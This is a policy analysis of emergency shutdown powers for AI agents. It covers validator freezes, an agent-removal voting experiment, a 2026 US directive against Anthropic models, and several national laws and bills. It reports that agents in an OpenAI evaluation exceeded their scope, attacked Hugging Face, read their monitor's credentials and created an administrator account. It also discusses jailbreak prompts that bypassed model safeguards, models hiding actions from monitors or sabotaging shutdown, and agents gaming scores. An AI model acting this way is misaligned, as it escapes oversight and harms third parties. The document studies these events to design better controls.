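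On 22 May 2025, an attacker took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on another blockchain, Sui. Many validators began to ignore transactions from the attacker's addresses, according to a Sui Foundation statement quoted in *Sui validators freeze majority of stolen funds in $220M Cetus hack* (2025). This froze $162 million without halting the chain, so other users could keep trading.

Returning the money required a stronger power, because a transfer normally needs the account holder's signature. Cetus asked for a vote on a change to Sui's software that would move the funds without the hackers' signatures. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, published these rules:

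- Each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake, the currency that it and its supporters had committed. The foundation's own stake did not count.
- Voting could last seven days, or end after two if the remaining votes could no longer change a "yes".
- More than half the stake had to vote "yes" or "no", and "yes" had to outweigh "no".
- The change would permit only two transfers, whose details the developers would specify in advance.
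- The money would go to a wallet that needed four of six keys. Cetus, the foundation and the auditor OtterSec would hold two each, so any two of them could move it but none could do so alone.

Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted in favour of the transfer, and the vote ended on 29 May, a week after the theft. Under the rules, a little over 25% of the stake could have approved it if turnout had been just above half.

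Cetus's customers could see the vote as a rescue, while a critic could see it as proof that validators can move anyone's money without consent. Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compares it to the vote that restored funds after the DAO hack and split the Ethereum community. Sui's validators froze the funds first and voted on the more drastic step of moving them only when the money could no longer escape. A panel overseeing AI agents could follow the same order, pausing agents immediately and voting later on whether to delete them or give their accounts to someone else.

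A single key-holder can act faster than a quorum. The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026) reports that Tether, which issues a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, says it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes after hackers attacked Binance on 29 October 2026. But Tether can freeze funds without anyone else's agreement. The payment company Conduit is suing it for freezing a wallet with $2.76 million for more than a year. *Криптовалюта с выключателем* (2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports Conduit's allegations that Tether gave no proper explanation, that the wallet had nothing to do with the police investigation behind the freeze, and that Tether kept earning income on the assets backing the frozen money. If the last allegation is true, Tether earned more the longer its own freeze lasted. A freeze that expires unless a second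 party renews it would limit this problem.

### A shutdown that cost its users money

MakerDAO, now called Sky, designed an emergency shutdown that a minority could trigger. Holders of its MKR tokens voted to govern the system behind Dai, another dollar-linked cryptocurrency. They could also deposit MKR in a program called the Emergency Shutdown Module, and once deposits reached a threshold, anyone could start the shutdown. The module was meant for critical bugs and for attacks by a malicious majority, which could have won any ordinary vote.

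Depositors lost their tokens permanently, even if too few others deposited to trigger a shutdown. The remaining holders could vote to compensate them, but Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* warns that compensation was not guaranteed. This loss showed that an alert was serious and made false alarms expensive.

The threshold was 50,000 MKR in MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)*. It later rose to 100,000, and in May 2022 MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting, Adjust the lid Parameter* (2022) proposed raising it to 150,000. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, a research note from about the same time, explains that if the threshold is low, an attacker could borrow and sell MKR, trigger the shutdown, and buy the tokens back cheaply after the price collapsed. The note assumes the attacker could borrow 110,000 MKR and the price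 would fall from $1,500 to $75, for a gain of $156.75 million before the cost of the deposit. It calculates the result for 150,000 MKR, and the other two rows follow from the same assumptions.

| Threshold | Cost of the deposit | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 MKR | $75 million | $81.75 million profit |
| 100,000 MKR | $150 million | $6.75 million profit |
| 150,000 MKR | $225 million | $68.25 million loss |

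Having to destroy tokens to trigger the shutdown deterred honest users as well as attackers. The note points out that holders who learned of a critical bug would probably do better by selling their tokens. Drills would not reveal this problem, because nobody has the same financial reason to sell during a drill. The note therefore suggests that the community consider disabling the module.

Deposits were also visible before they reached the threshold, so the majority could anticipate a shutdown and disarm the module first. Sky advised anyone with too few tokens to organise support privately before depositing. A panel overseeing AI agents has a similar reason to keep individual alerts secret until it reaches its quorum, at least if the operator might remove validators or the agents could read the alerts.

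A proposal from Sky (2025) disabled the module by setting the required deposit to infinity. Token holders passed it on 16 May 2025 and it took effect on 19 May, according to MakerDAO's *Legacy Executive Proposals*. The proposal also added a narrower safeguard called Protego, which lets token holders cancel an approved change during the waiting period before it takes effect, which was 48 hours at the time. Protego can block a harmful decision without shutting down the whole system, but it depends on the voters the old module was supposed to bypass.

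### When agents vote on their own number

Agents could also act as validators and vote on reductions themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested this in GovSim, a simulated fishery that five agents share for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round, and any agent that cannot cover a shortfall from its savings leaves the game permanently. The remaining fish double after each round, up to the lake's capacity. In the harshest of three versions, the capacity falls from 100 to 56, which can sustain a catch of 28 a round, enough for four agents but not five.

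The agents can propose rules as short computer programs, including rules that deactivate members. A dry run shows each proposal's immediate effects. Proposals pass by majority vote, and approved rules run again every round. Rehm used eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral Small 4 and Large 3. Each model played each version five times. The agents made 2,171 valid proposals in the basic voting games.

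| Type of rule | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the dry run naming who would go | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would take effect only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The agents often proposed removals but passed only six of the 366 proposals that named someone. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent in the harshest version wrote one of the six, "emergency_population_cap". Its dry run removed four of the five agents, including its author, and it passed by three votes to two. All three votes in favour came from agents that it would remove, and the one agent that would stay voted against it. That game was the only one of the 40 basic voting games in the harshest version to reach the twelfth round without any agent starving.

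The cap worked, but it was a poor rule. It was described as a temporary cap with a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been active and had no step to bring removed agents back. When the capacity was 56, the formula always left exactly one agent, although a full lake could feed four. A validator that read only the description would have approved a different rule from the one in the code.

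Rehm then took one removal rule from one of the games and varied what voters saw, collecting 2,382 usable votes. Approval was 8% when the dry run named the agent that would be removed immediately, 15% when it showed that an agent would be removed but not which one, and 55% when the removal would come later and the dry run showed no one leaving. Most voters in the last group mentioned the removal in their reasons, so oversight alone does not explain the higher approval. In a separate test, voters considered a proposal to remove another agent without a documented violation, public evidence or a prior warning. Telling them that removal required all three cut approval by 28 percentage points.

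Agents faced obstacles to survival besides voting. When one agent could enact rules alone, every proposed removal took effect, but only six of 40 games in the harshest version ended without starvation. With extended reasoning, there were 11 such games, all involving removals.

The experiment used small groups, a single game and models that were not the strongest available. All five voters in a game also ran on the same model, so their votes were far from independent. Even so, the results are a good reason not to make an emergency reduction depend on the votes of the agents it would remove. Before an emergency, an operator can set a population cap and the order of removal, and have someone check the code.

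### Rewards, penalties and protection

A validator that loses more from a false alarm than it gains from a correct one will tend to stay silent. Suppose it receives a reward R for a correct alert and pays a penalty F for a false one. It gains on average from raising the alarm only if the probability of danger exceeds F/(F + R). Under the stopping rule, the operator's threshold is C/(C + H), where C is the cost of a wrongful stop and H is the net harm that a rightful one prevents. The two thresholds match if R/F = H/C.

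For the online shop, where H is 100 times C, the reward should be 100 times the penalty. If the two were equal, the validator would not send an alert until the probability of danger reached 50%, although the shop should act at 1%. For the hospitals or banks, where H is twice C, the reward should be twice the penalty. A penalty for missing a real danger would lower the threshold, as a larger reward would, and would also discourage validators from collecting a fee without checking anything.

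These payments require someone to decide whether an alert was correct, which is difficult because a successful stop prevents the harm that would have confirmed it. Penalising fabricated evidence or careless checks is therefore safer than penalising every alert that isn't followed by damage. Large rewards also give people a motive to cause the danger. After its halt, BNB Chain planned rewards of $1 million for each significant bug found and up to 10% of any recovered funds for catching hackers. Such a programme has to exclude anyone who helped cause the incident.

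Paying validators for agreeing with the majority would encourage them to copy one another, which would undermine the independence a quorum needs. Each validator could instead submit a sealed verdict before seeing the others' verdicts.

Tomašev and colleagues would make agents put money at risk too, by depositing a bond before taking on a task with serious consequences. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to an insurance pool or to the injured party. The overseer would not keep the money, so it would have less reason to find fault. Bonds, quorums with graded powers, and payments tied to the accuracy of alerts have only been proposed for AI agents.

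Validators also need protection from the operator. After an unwelcome alert, an outside evaluator could lose its access, an employee could lose their job, and a cloud provider could be sued by the customer whose agents it halted. An operator that promises not to punish staff for pausing agents in good faith could extend that promise to validators and let them keep their access until an independent review ends. Validators could also send their evidence to a third party when they raise the alarm, so that the operator cannot delete the only record of why they raised it.

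## Orders by public authorities under laws in force

A public authority can compel an operator that ignores its own staff and every outside validator. An order's effect depends on its target. A sales ban leaves copies already in use running, suspending a service cuts off its users, and halting a system in operation ends whatever its agents are doing. Most AI laws provide for none of these orders. The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on an export control, which restricts what foreigners may receive.

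### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, and classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the ban covered its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The government hasn't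 published the letter, and Perez notes that its legal basis remains unstated. He also cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off all users because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Any operator that can only shut down completely would have to do the same to comply with a partial order.

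An agent that ran on Fable 5 lost its model that evening, but its program, credentials and queued tasks remained. Its owner could connect it to a different model, including Anthropic's other models, which stayed available. The order affected running agents only because they depended on a model that foreigners could use.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. In response to these prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The letter gave no details, and at first Anthropic received only verbal evidence.

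Anthropic complied but objected. It said the technique was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding set a standard that would stop nearly all new releases if applied to every company. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set out the process, with clear rules and technical evidence.

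Anthropic later ran tests that supported part of this case. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government disclosed no specific finding of its own for outsiders to compare with it.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government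 standoff*.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is odd because, in an order issued ten days before the directive, the president had set up only voluntary testing and expressly declined to authorise compulsory clearance of new models.

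The two sides had no shared way to measure how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it needs and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A future order could use a score on such a scale as its threshold, though the companies drafting the scale are among those that would receive the orders.

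### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly as products, and its best-known stop provision governs how they are designed. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under Article 26(5), a company using such a system must suspend use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed.

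Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the part of the Act that contains them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as education and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

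Even after that, the rules will not cover many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The refund agents in the invented shop, for example, would probably not need a stop button. If an agent does have one, no public authority may press it or order someone else to press it.

Authorities get their powers from other articles, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, evaluates systems suspected of endangering health, safety or fundamental rights. If a system breaks the Act, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator doesn't, the authority must impose restrictions itself.

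A withdrawal only ends supply, but a recall can be used against a running agent because the Act defines recall to include taking a system out of service or disabling its use. The authority has to find a breach first, however, and the high-risk rules that a dangerous agent would be most likely to break don't apply until December 2027. Until then, the authority must rely on rules already in effect, such as the list of prohibited practices.

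Article 82 is meant for high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. The authority can require the operator to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk. However, the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act, so it is hard to see what Article 82 could cover today.

Article 93(1)(c) applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents. Where necessary and appropriate, the European Commission may require a model's provider to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Of the EU's current powers, this is the closest to the June directive. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, a withdrawal could take it away from every agent in the EU that uses it, but any copies people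 have downloaded will keep running.

The 2026 amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising systems built by the developer of the underlying model. The office can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system or keep its data, and impose daily penalties. An agent that another firm builds on the same model stays under national supervision, so two agents that use the same model and cause the same damage can have different supervisors.

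The AI Office's procedures suit an investigation better than an emergency. The Office must send an operator its preliminary findings before formally declaring a breach. When a national authority asks it to look into a system, it may take up to four months to say whether it will act. These steps protect companies from unexplained orders like the one Anthropic received, but they take far longer than 90 minutes.

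The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market (text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Even if OpenAI had run its July evaluation in Europe, the Act would probably not have covered the unreleased research model in the attack on Hugging Face, although the model's agents were causing damage outside the laboratory.

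### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea has the most direct power on paper. As Perez describes it, Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to a system's developer, provider or user, who must comply unless they have good cause not to. The provision dates from 2020, before today's agents existed.

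The law's weakness is that it does not require anyone to build the shutdown function. The science minister can only recommend building it, so a company may receive a shutdown request that it has no means of carrying out. Lawmakers also did not name a lead agency, so two agencies could send conflicting requests to different companies. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister investigate a violation and then order the company to end it. That law mentions emergency shutdown only in a clause that funds research into how to do it.

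Perez considers Vietnam's allocation of responsibility the most complete of any national law he examined. Article 12 of its Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. Government agencies can also require a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to do so. Systems already running have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authorities can still request a halt if they determine that a system could cause serious harm.

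China's rules aim mainly to control information. Under measures from 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. Newer measures on AI that imitates human interaction, which took effect on 15 July 2026, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to keep the records. Under the same measures, regulators can suspend new registrations or related services, and can order the service stopped if the provider refuses to make corrections. These powers can disconnect users from a chatbot, but none was designed to halt an agent already working in other companies' systems.

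| Provision | Who can order a stop | Required finding | What the stop reaches | Applies now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Art. 14(4)(e) | No authority; the system's overseer can stop it | None | Running system | From December 2027 |
| EU, Art. 26(5) | No authority; the company using the system must suspend it | That company has reason to see a risk | Its own use | From December 2027 |
| EU, Art. 79 | National authority | The system poses a risk and breaks the Act | Sale, or use if recalled | Yes, for rules already in effect |
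| EU, Art. 82 | National authority | A high-risk system complies but poses a risk | Sale, or use if recalled | Formally, but the high-risk category is postponed |
| EU, Art. 93(1)(c) | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Availability of the model | Yes |
| Korea, Art. 60 | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Running system | Yes |
| Vietnam, Art. 12 | Government agencies | Serious incident | Running system | Yes, with time for older systems to comply |
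| China, 2023 measures | Regulators | Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | Service | Yes |
| China, 2026 measures | Regulators | Refusal to correct, for a full stop | Service | Yes |

### Seven laws out of forty

Perez compared forty laws, standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. He looked for binding requirements of three kinds: a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the ability to halt. He found at least one in only seven, namely the EU's AI Act, Korea's two laws, Vietnam's law, China's two sets of measures and California's AI Transparency Act.

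The count is generous, since it includes laws as narrow as California's. If a licensee modifies an AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours and the licensee must stop using the system, but everyone else's copies keep running. Only EU law, the older Korean law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation, and EU law leaves this to private companies. None of the forty covers chips, the power supply or the servers that run a deployed agent's program. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a US federal power to order shutdowns, but Congress hasn't passed it.

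The total depends on what Perez chose to include. He counted laws that have passed but don't yet apply, relied on translations of the Chinese rules, and doesn't claim the list is exhaustive. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, although Texas can suspend the authorisation of an unsafe self-driving car. He also left out general laws, including the export controls behind the June directive.

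For years, authorities have used such laws to stop AI systems. In 2021, California's motor vehicle department suspended the self-driving company Pony.ai's permit for driverless tests, and in 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had trained on users' faces without proper consent. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them, because outsiders can't easily confirm that no copy of a model survives.

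### What was missing when nobody stopped the system

Perez's second study found no stop in about 80% of AI incidents. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, as it stood in May 2026. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his questions. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then independently classified the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Where they disagreed, Perez applied rules he had fixed beforehand, and he decided cases involving agentic systems or physical harm himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

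That left 1,213 incidents, 972 of them without any stop. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private organisations such as the developer, 58 were orders from government agencies, 41 came from courts and 34 came from platforms or cloud providers. The other 32 were automatic cutoffs inside the system.

The next table divides the incidents by how independently the system acted. Perez counts a system as agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, so he includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. The first two rows of outcomes are calculated from the percentages and totals he reports.

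| Outcome | Not agentic | Assists a human decision | Agentic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone or something stopped it | 155 | 48 | 38 | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 190 | 103 | 47 | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal authority | 467 | 34 | 5 | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 71 | 25 | 30 | 126 |
| **Incidents** | **883** | **210** | **120** | **1,213** |

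In 632 cases a stop was possible but did not happen, and in 506 of them the missing element was legal. One example is COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented errors and racial bias, and anyone running the software could have switched it off. But the courts that heard challenges allowed its use to continue, and no other body stepped in. The remedy for such cases is a law that gives someone the power to order a stop, since the technical means already exist.

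In 30 of 35 such cases involving agentic systems, the technology was missing. In 2016, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. It could not recognise the hazard in time, so a legal power to halt it would not have protected the child. The remedy here is to require companies to build and maintain a means of stopping the system before they deploy it. Perez proposes such a duty for whoever controls each halt site. Korea's Article 60 provides only a legal power to halt, so an agency can demand a shutdown function that nobody had to install.

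The table also points to a third problem, which is that available stops go unused. This happened in 47 of the 82 agentic incidents that nobody stopped (57%), compared with 26% for non-agentic systems. Similarly, when OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board on 27 June 2026, they let the run continue. In such cases, it might help to require agents to pause by default, or to let an outside authority order the operator to use the switch it has. Giving the operator a new legal power or a new switch would not help.

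Only six of the 30 technical gaps in agentic systems involved software agents. The rest involved 15 vehicles, eight robots and one other system. Six cases are too few to show whether the technical share differs for software agents. It might be lower, because a program that works through online accounts is usually easier to disconnect than a moving car, but it might be higher for large populations of software agents.

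The legal figure is also open to question because it includes deepfakes and other fabricated media spread through platforms. Perez classified these as legal gaps because he thought the victims' main problem was that no one had a legal duty to act. He acknowledges that reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible either, and that other researchers might classify many of these cases as technical.

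The classifications are also uncertain. Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was possible in only 60%. Perez has no agreement rate for the choice between a legal and a technical gap. He rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which Claude and Codex had agreed, and changed the classification of five. He did not include the breakdown by autonomy in the hypotheses he registered in advance.

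### When the company judges its own danger

Most stop provisions take effect only when someone decides that a threshold has been crossed, and the decision often falls to the company that would have to stop. Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, the company using a high-risk system must decide whether it presents a risk, but that company can't inspect the underlying model and depends on the provider's instructions. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, signatories agree to withhold or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each signatory decides what is acceptable. In China, a provider must limit or stop a service when it discovers a major threat.

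A company in this position can apply the threshold that suits its own finances, which may be far higher than the one that suits society as a whole. It could do so in good faith, because phrases such as "reason to consider" do not specify a number. A company that monitors its agents less closely will also find fewer reasons to stop them.

Perez found only two danger thresholds that don't depend on the company's judgement. Korea's is imminent harm to life or body, and Vietnam's, in its rules for older systems, is a finding by the authorities that there is serious harm. The other external triggers, such as Article 79, apply only after an authority has detected a breach, and much of the evidence of a breach would also come from the company.

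Regulators of aircraft, railways and chemical plants also depend on what companies tell them, but they can test it. Airlines must report certain events, keep engineers who understand their aircraft, and face investigators who are independent of the airline and the manufacturer. A hospital that uses an AI agent has no comparable knowledge of the model and no independent investigator to call. It can suspend its own use and report the problem, but it has no say in whether the agent keeps running elsewhere.

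Letting the government decide removes the company's conflict of interest but doesn't guarantee better evidence. In June, officials relied on a report from researchers at another company and gave Anthropic no written explanation. To address both problems, Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence, and requiring reasons for every emergency order.

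### Deadlines in days, agents in minutes

An authority that doesn't monitor agents itself must wait for someone to report a danger. The main deadlines are long for an incident that is spreading.

| Rule | Maximum time |
|---|---|
| California and New York: report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU: report a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
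| EU: report an incident that caused a death | 10 days |
| EU: report any other serious incident | 15 days |
| EU, Art. 79: correct, withdraw or recall a system after an adverse finding | 15 working days |

The EU's reporting deadlines apply to high-risk systems, so they will have little effect before December 2027. New York's current text takes effect on 1 January 2027. In California and New York, reports go to officials who may have no power over the model. California's law, for example, covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but gives nobody authority to interrupt the model.

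Agents that start 50 new copies a minute would add 72,000 in 24 hours, 144,000 in two days and more than a million in 15 days, if they had enough servers and money. The July attack did not require such growth. Its agents first took data from Hugging Face on 11 July. If reporting deadlines had run from that date, a two-day report would have been due on 13 July, as the attack was ending, and a 15-day report on 26 July, five days after OpenAI told the public.

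A company may report before these deadlines. Reports also help regulators learn from incidents that are already over, and 15 days is reasonable for that purpose. An emergency stop needs a separate channel, such as an alert that reaches the authority and the operator's engineers at the same time.

Even that would work only if the operator recognised its own agents as the cause. The June directive took effect within hours partly because the Commerce Department knew which company to write to. In July, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were in its systems, and OpenAI took until 20 July to find the connection, so an authority would not have known where to send an order, whatever its legal powers.

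## Proposed emergency powers in the United States

On 23 July 2026, three days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) (H.R. 9917). The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Two other bills in Congress would do less, and California's governor wants a similar power for his state.

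### Whom the bill covers

An AI system falls under the bill if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The bill covers a company if it runs such a system or a product built on one, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

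The department would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. A threshold set in dollars needs such updates. If cloud prices halved, a model that costs $150 million to develop today would cost $75 million and no longer meet the definition, although it would be just as capable.

These conditions cover companies that develop and sell large models, but not most companies that run agents. The hypothetical online shop has 1,000 agents but doesn't sell access to them, so the department couldn't order the shop to shut them down. It could order the model's developer to suspend the shop's account. The agents would then lose their model but keep their credentials, as happened with Fable 5 in June. The bill contains nothing about how many agents are running or how fast they start new ones.

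### From incident to order

Within the same 90 days, the department would have to require each company to maintain the ability to stop inference (running the trained model to produce outputs), end users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk, and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report any of four kinds of "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

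| Covered incident | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No |
| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Yes |
| The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
| Loss of control: the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | No |

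An emergency order would then go through these steps.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Determine that a covered incident has occurred | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | None |
| Order action proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy | The Secretary of Homeland Security | None |
| Preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users, and confirm that it has carried out the order | The company | As soon as practicable |
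| Check compliance through an audit, remote data or an inspection | The department | None |
| Petition for reconsideration | The company | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force |
| Answer the petition | The department | Five days; silence counts as refusal |
| Ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, for review | The company | 60 days after the order |

The secretary must consult the other two officials but doesn't need their agreement. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the department would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would have no direct access to a developer's servers, so the developer would carry out every shutdown itself. A shutdown under the bill would preserve the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, rather than delete them, so investigators could examine the model later.

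A company that took its full 48 hours to petition could wait a week for an answer while the order remained in force. The order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no test for lifting it and no deadline for the court. The secretary must report the reasons for the order to Congress but doesn't have to give them to the company, which has only those two days to write its petition.

A company that violated the emergency provisions could face fines of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing, compared with $2 million for other violations. A company that earned more than $20 million a day ($7.3 billion a year) from a single model would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines, although the department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

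Another clause weakens the penalty further by excusing any violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery, with no exception for emergency orders. A company whose switch failed when it received a shutdown order could take 28 days to repair it and owe nothing, while deliberately defying the order for the same period could cost it $560 million.

### "Has occurred"

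Under the emergency clause, the secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred" before ordering a slowdown or shutdown. The sponsors, however, describe a power to act on risk. In his opinion article *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), Lieu writes that the secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown of a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". The words "credible risk" appear in a separate passage, about graduated measures that the department must consider requiring companies to build. A company might therefore have a throttle designed for early warnings that the government could not order it to use until an incident had occurred.

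If agents were about to disable a hospital network, the secretary could not use the death-and-damage category to prevent the harm, because it applies only once ten people have died or losses have reached $100 million. The other three categories allow earlier action, because a first attempt to hide from a monitor is a covered incident even if it harms nobody.

The loss-of-control category has the opposite weakness, because it could cover minor faults. Suppose the shop's refund agents ran on a covered model and began paying everyone who complained, because happy customers raised their scores. Their operator never intended that goal, so this would be a covered incident if the definition were read literally. The secretary's power would still apply, although the action ordered would have to be proportionate.

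Lieu also calls the response "graduated by design", with a shutdown only when nothing less will do. Under the text, an order must be proportionate, but the secretary need not try milder measures first. The department must consider requiring companies to be able to reduce computing power, disable one capability or move users to an earlier version, but it need not require any of these. If it didn't, a company might have no option between suspending individual accounts and cutting off everyone.

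### Whether the July attack would have qualified

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the attack on Hugging Face and the June directive against Anthropic. The draft the office published is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its drafters were not writing with the attack in mind. It is doubtful whether their wording covers it.

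A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking an evaluation, so the company could claim that this exclusion applied. A good counterargument is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's production servers were not part of one. OpenAI itself said that the models had exceeded the evaluation's intended scope, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). On this reading, the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or confine it to controlled environments, so a company could argue that the exclusion still covers an evaluation after its agents get out.

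A company's lawyers could also argue that agents pursuing their assigned goal are not out of control. They could quote Lieu, who writes that the model "was just trying to finish its homework". If he is right, it was pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it, but by means OpenAI had not allowed. The department could answer by citing the bill's examples of lost control, which include subverting a monitoring mechanism and changing safety restrictions without permission. By 19 July, the agents had read credentials for the tool that monitored them and had created an administrator account.

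It is also unclear whether the bill covers an unreleased model. Most of the attack came from a research model that no customer could use and earned nothing. OpenAI would be a covered company because of its commercial models, and the research model might well have met the $100 million test. But the definition of a covered company refers to selling and earning revenue from "such technology", which could mean the department has to apply the definition to each model separately.

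Including the attack clearly fits the sponsors' purpose, but the company could use the wording to dispute all three points. A court could settle them later, but an official with an hour to decide might hesitate. The largest doubt would disappear if the exclusion ended as soon as a system under test reached anything outside the test.

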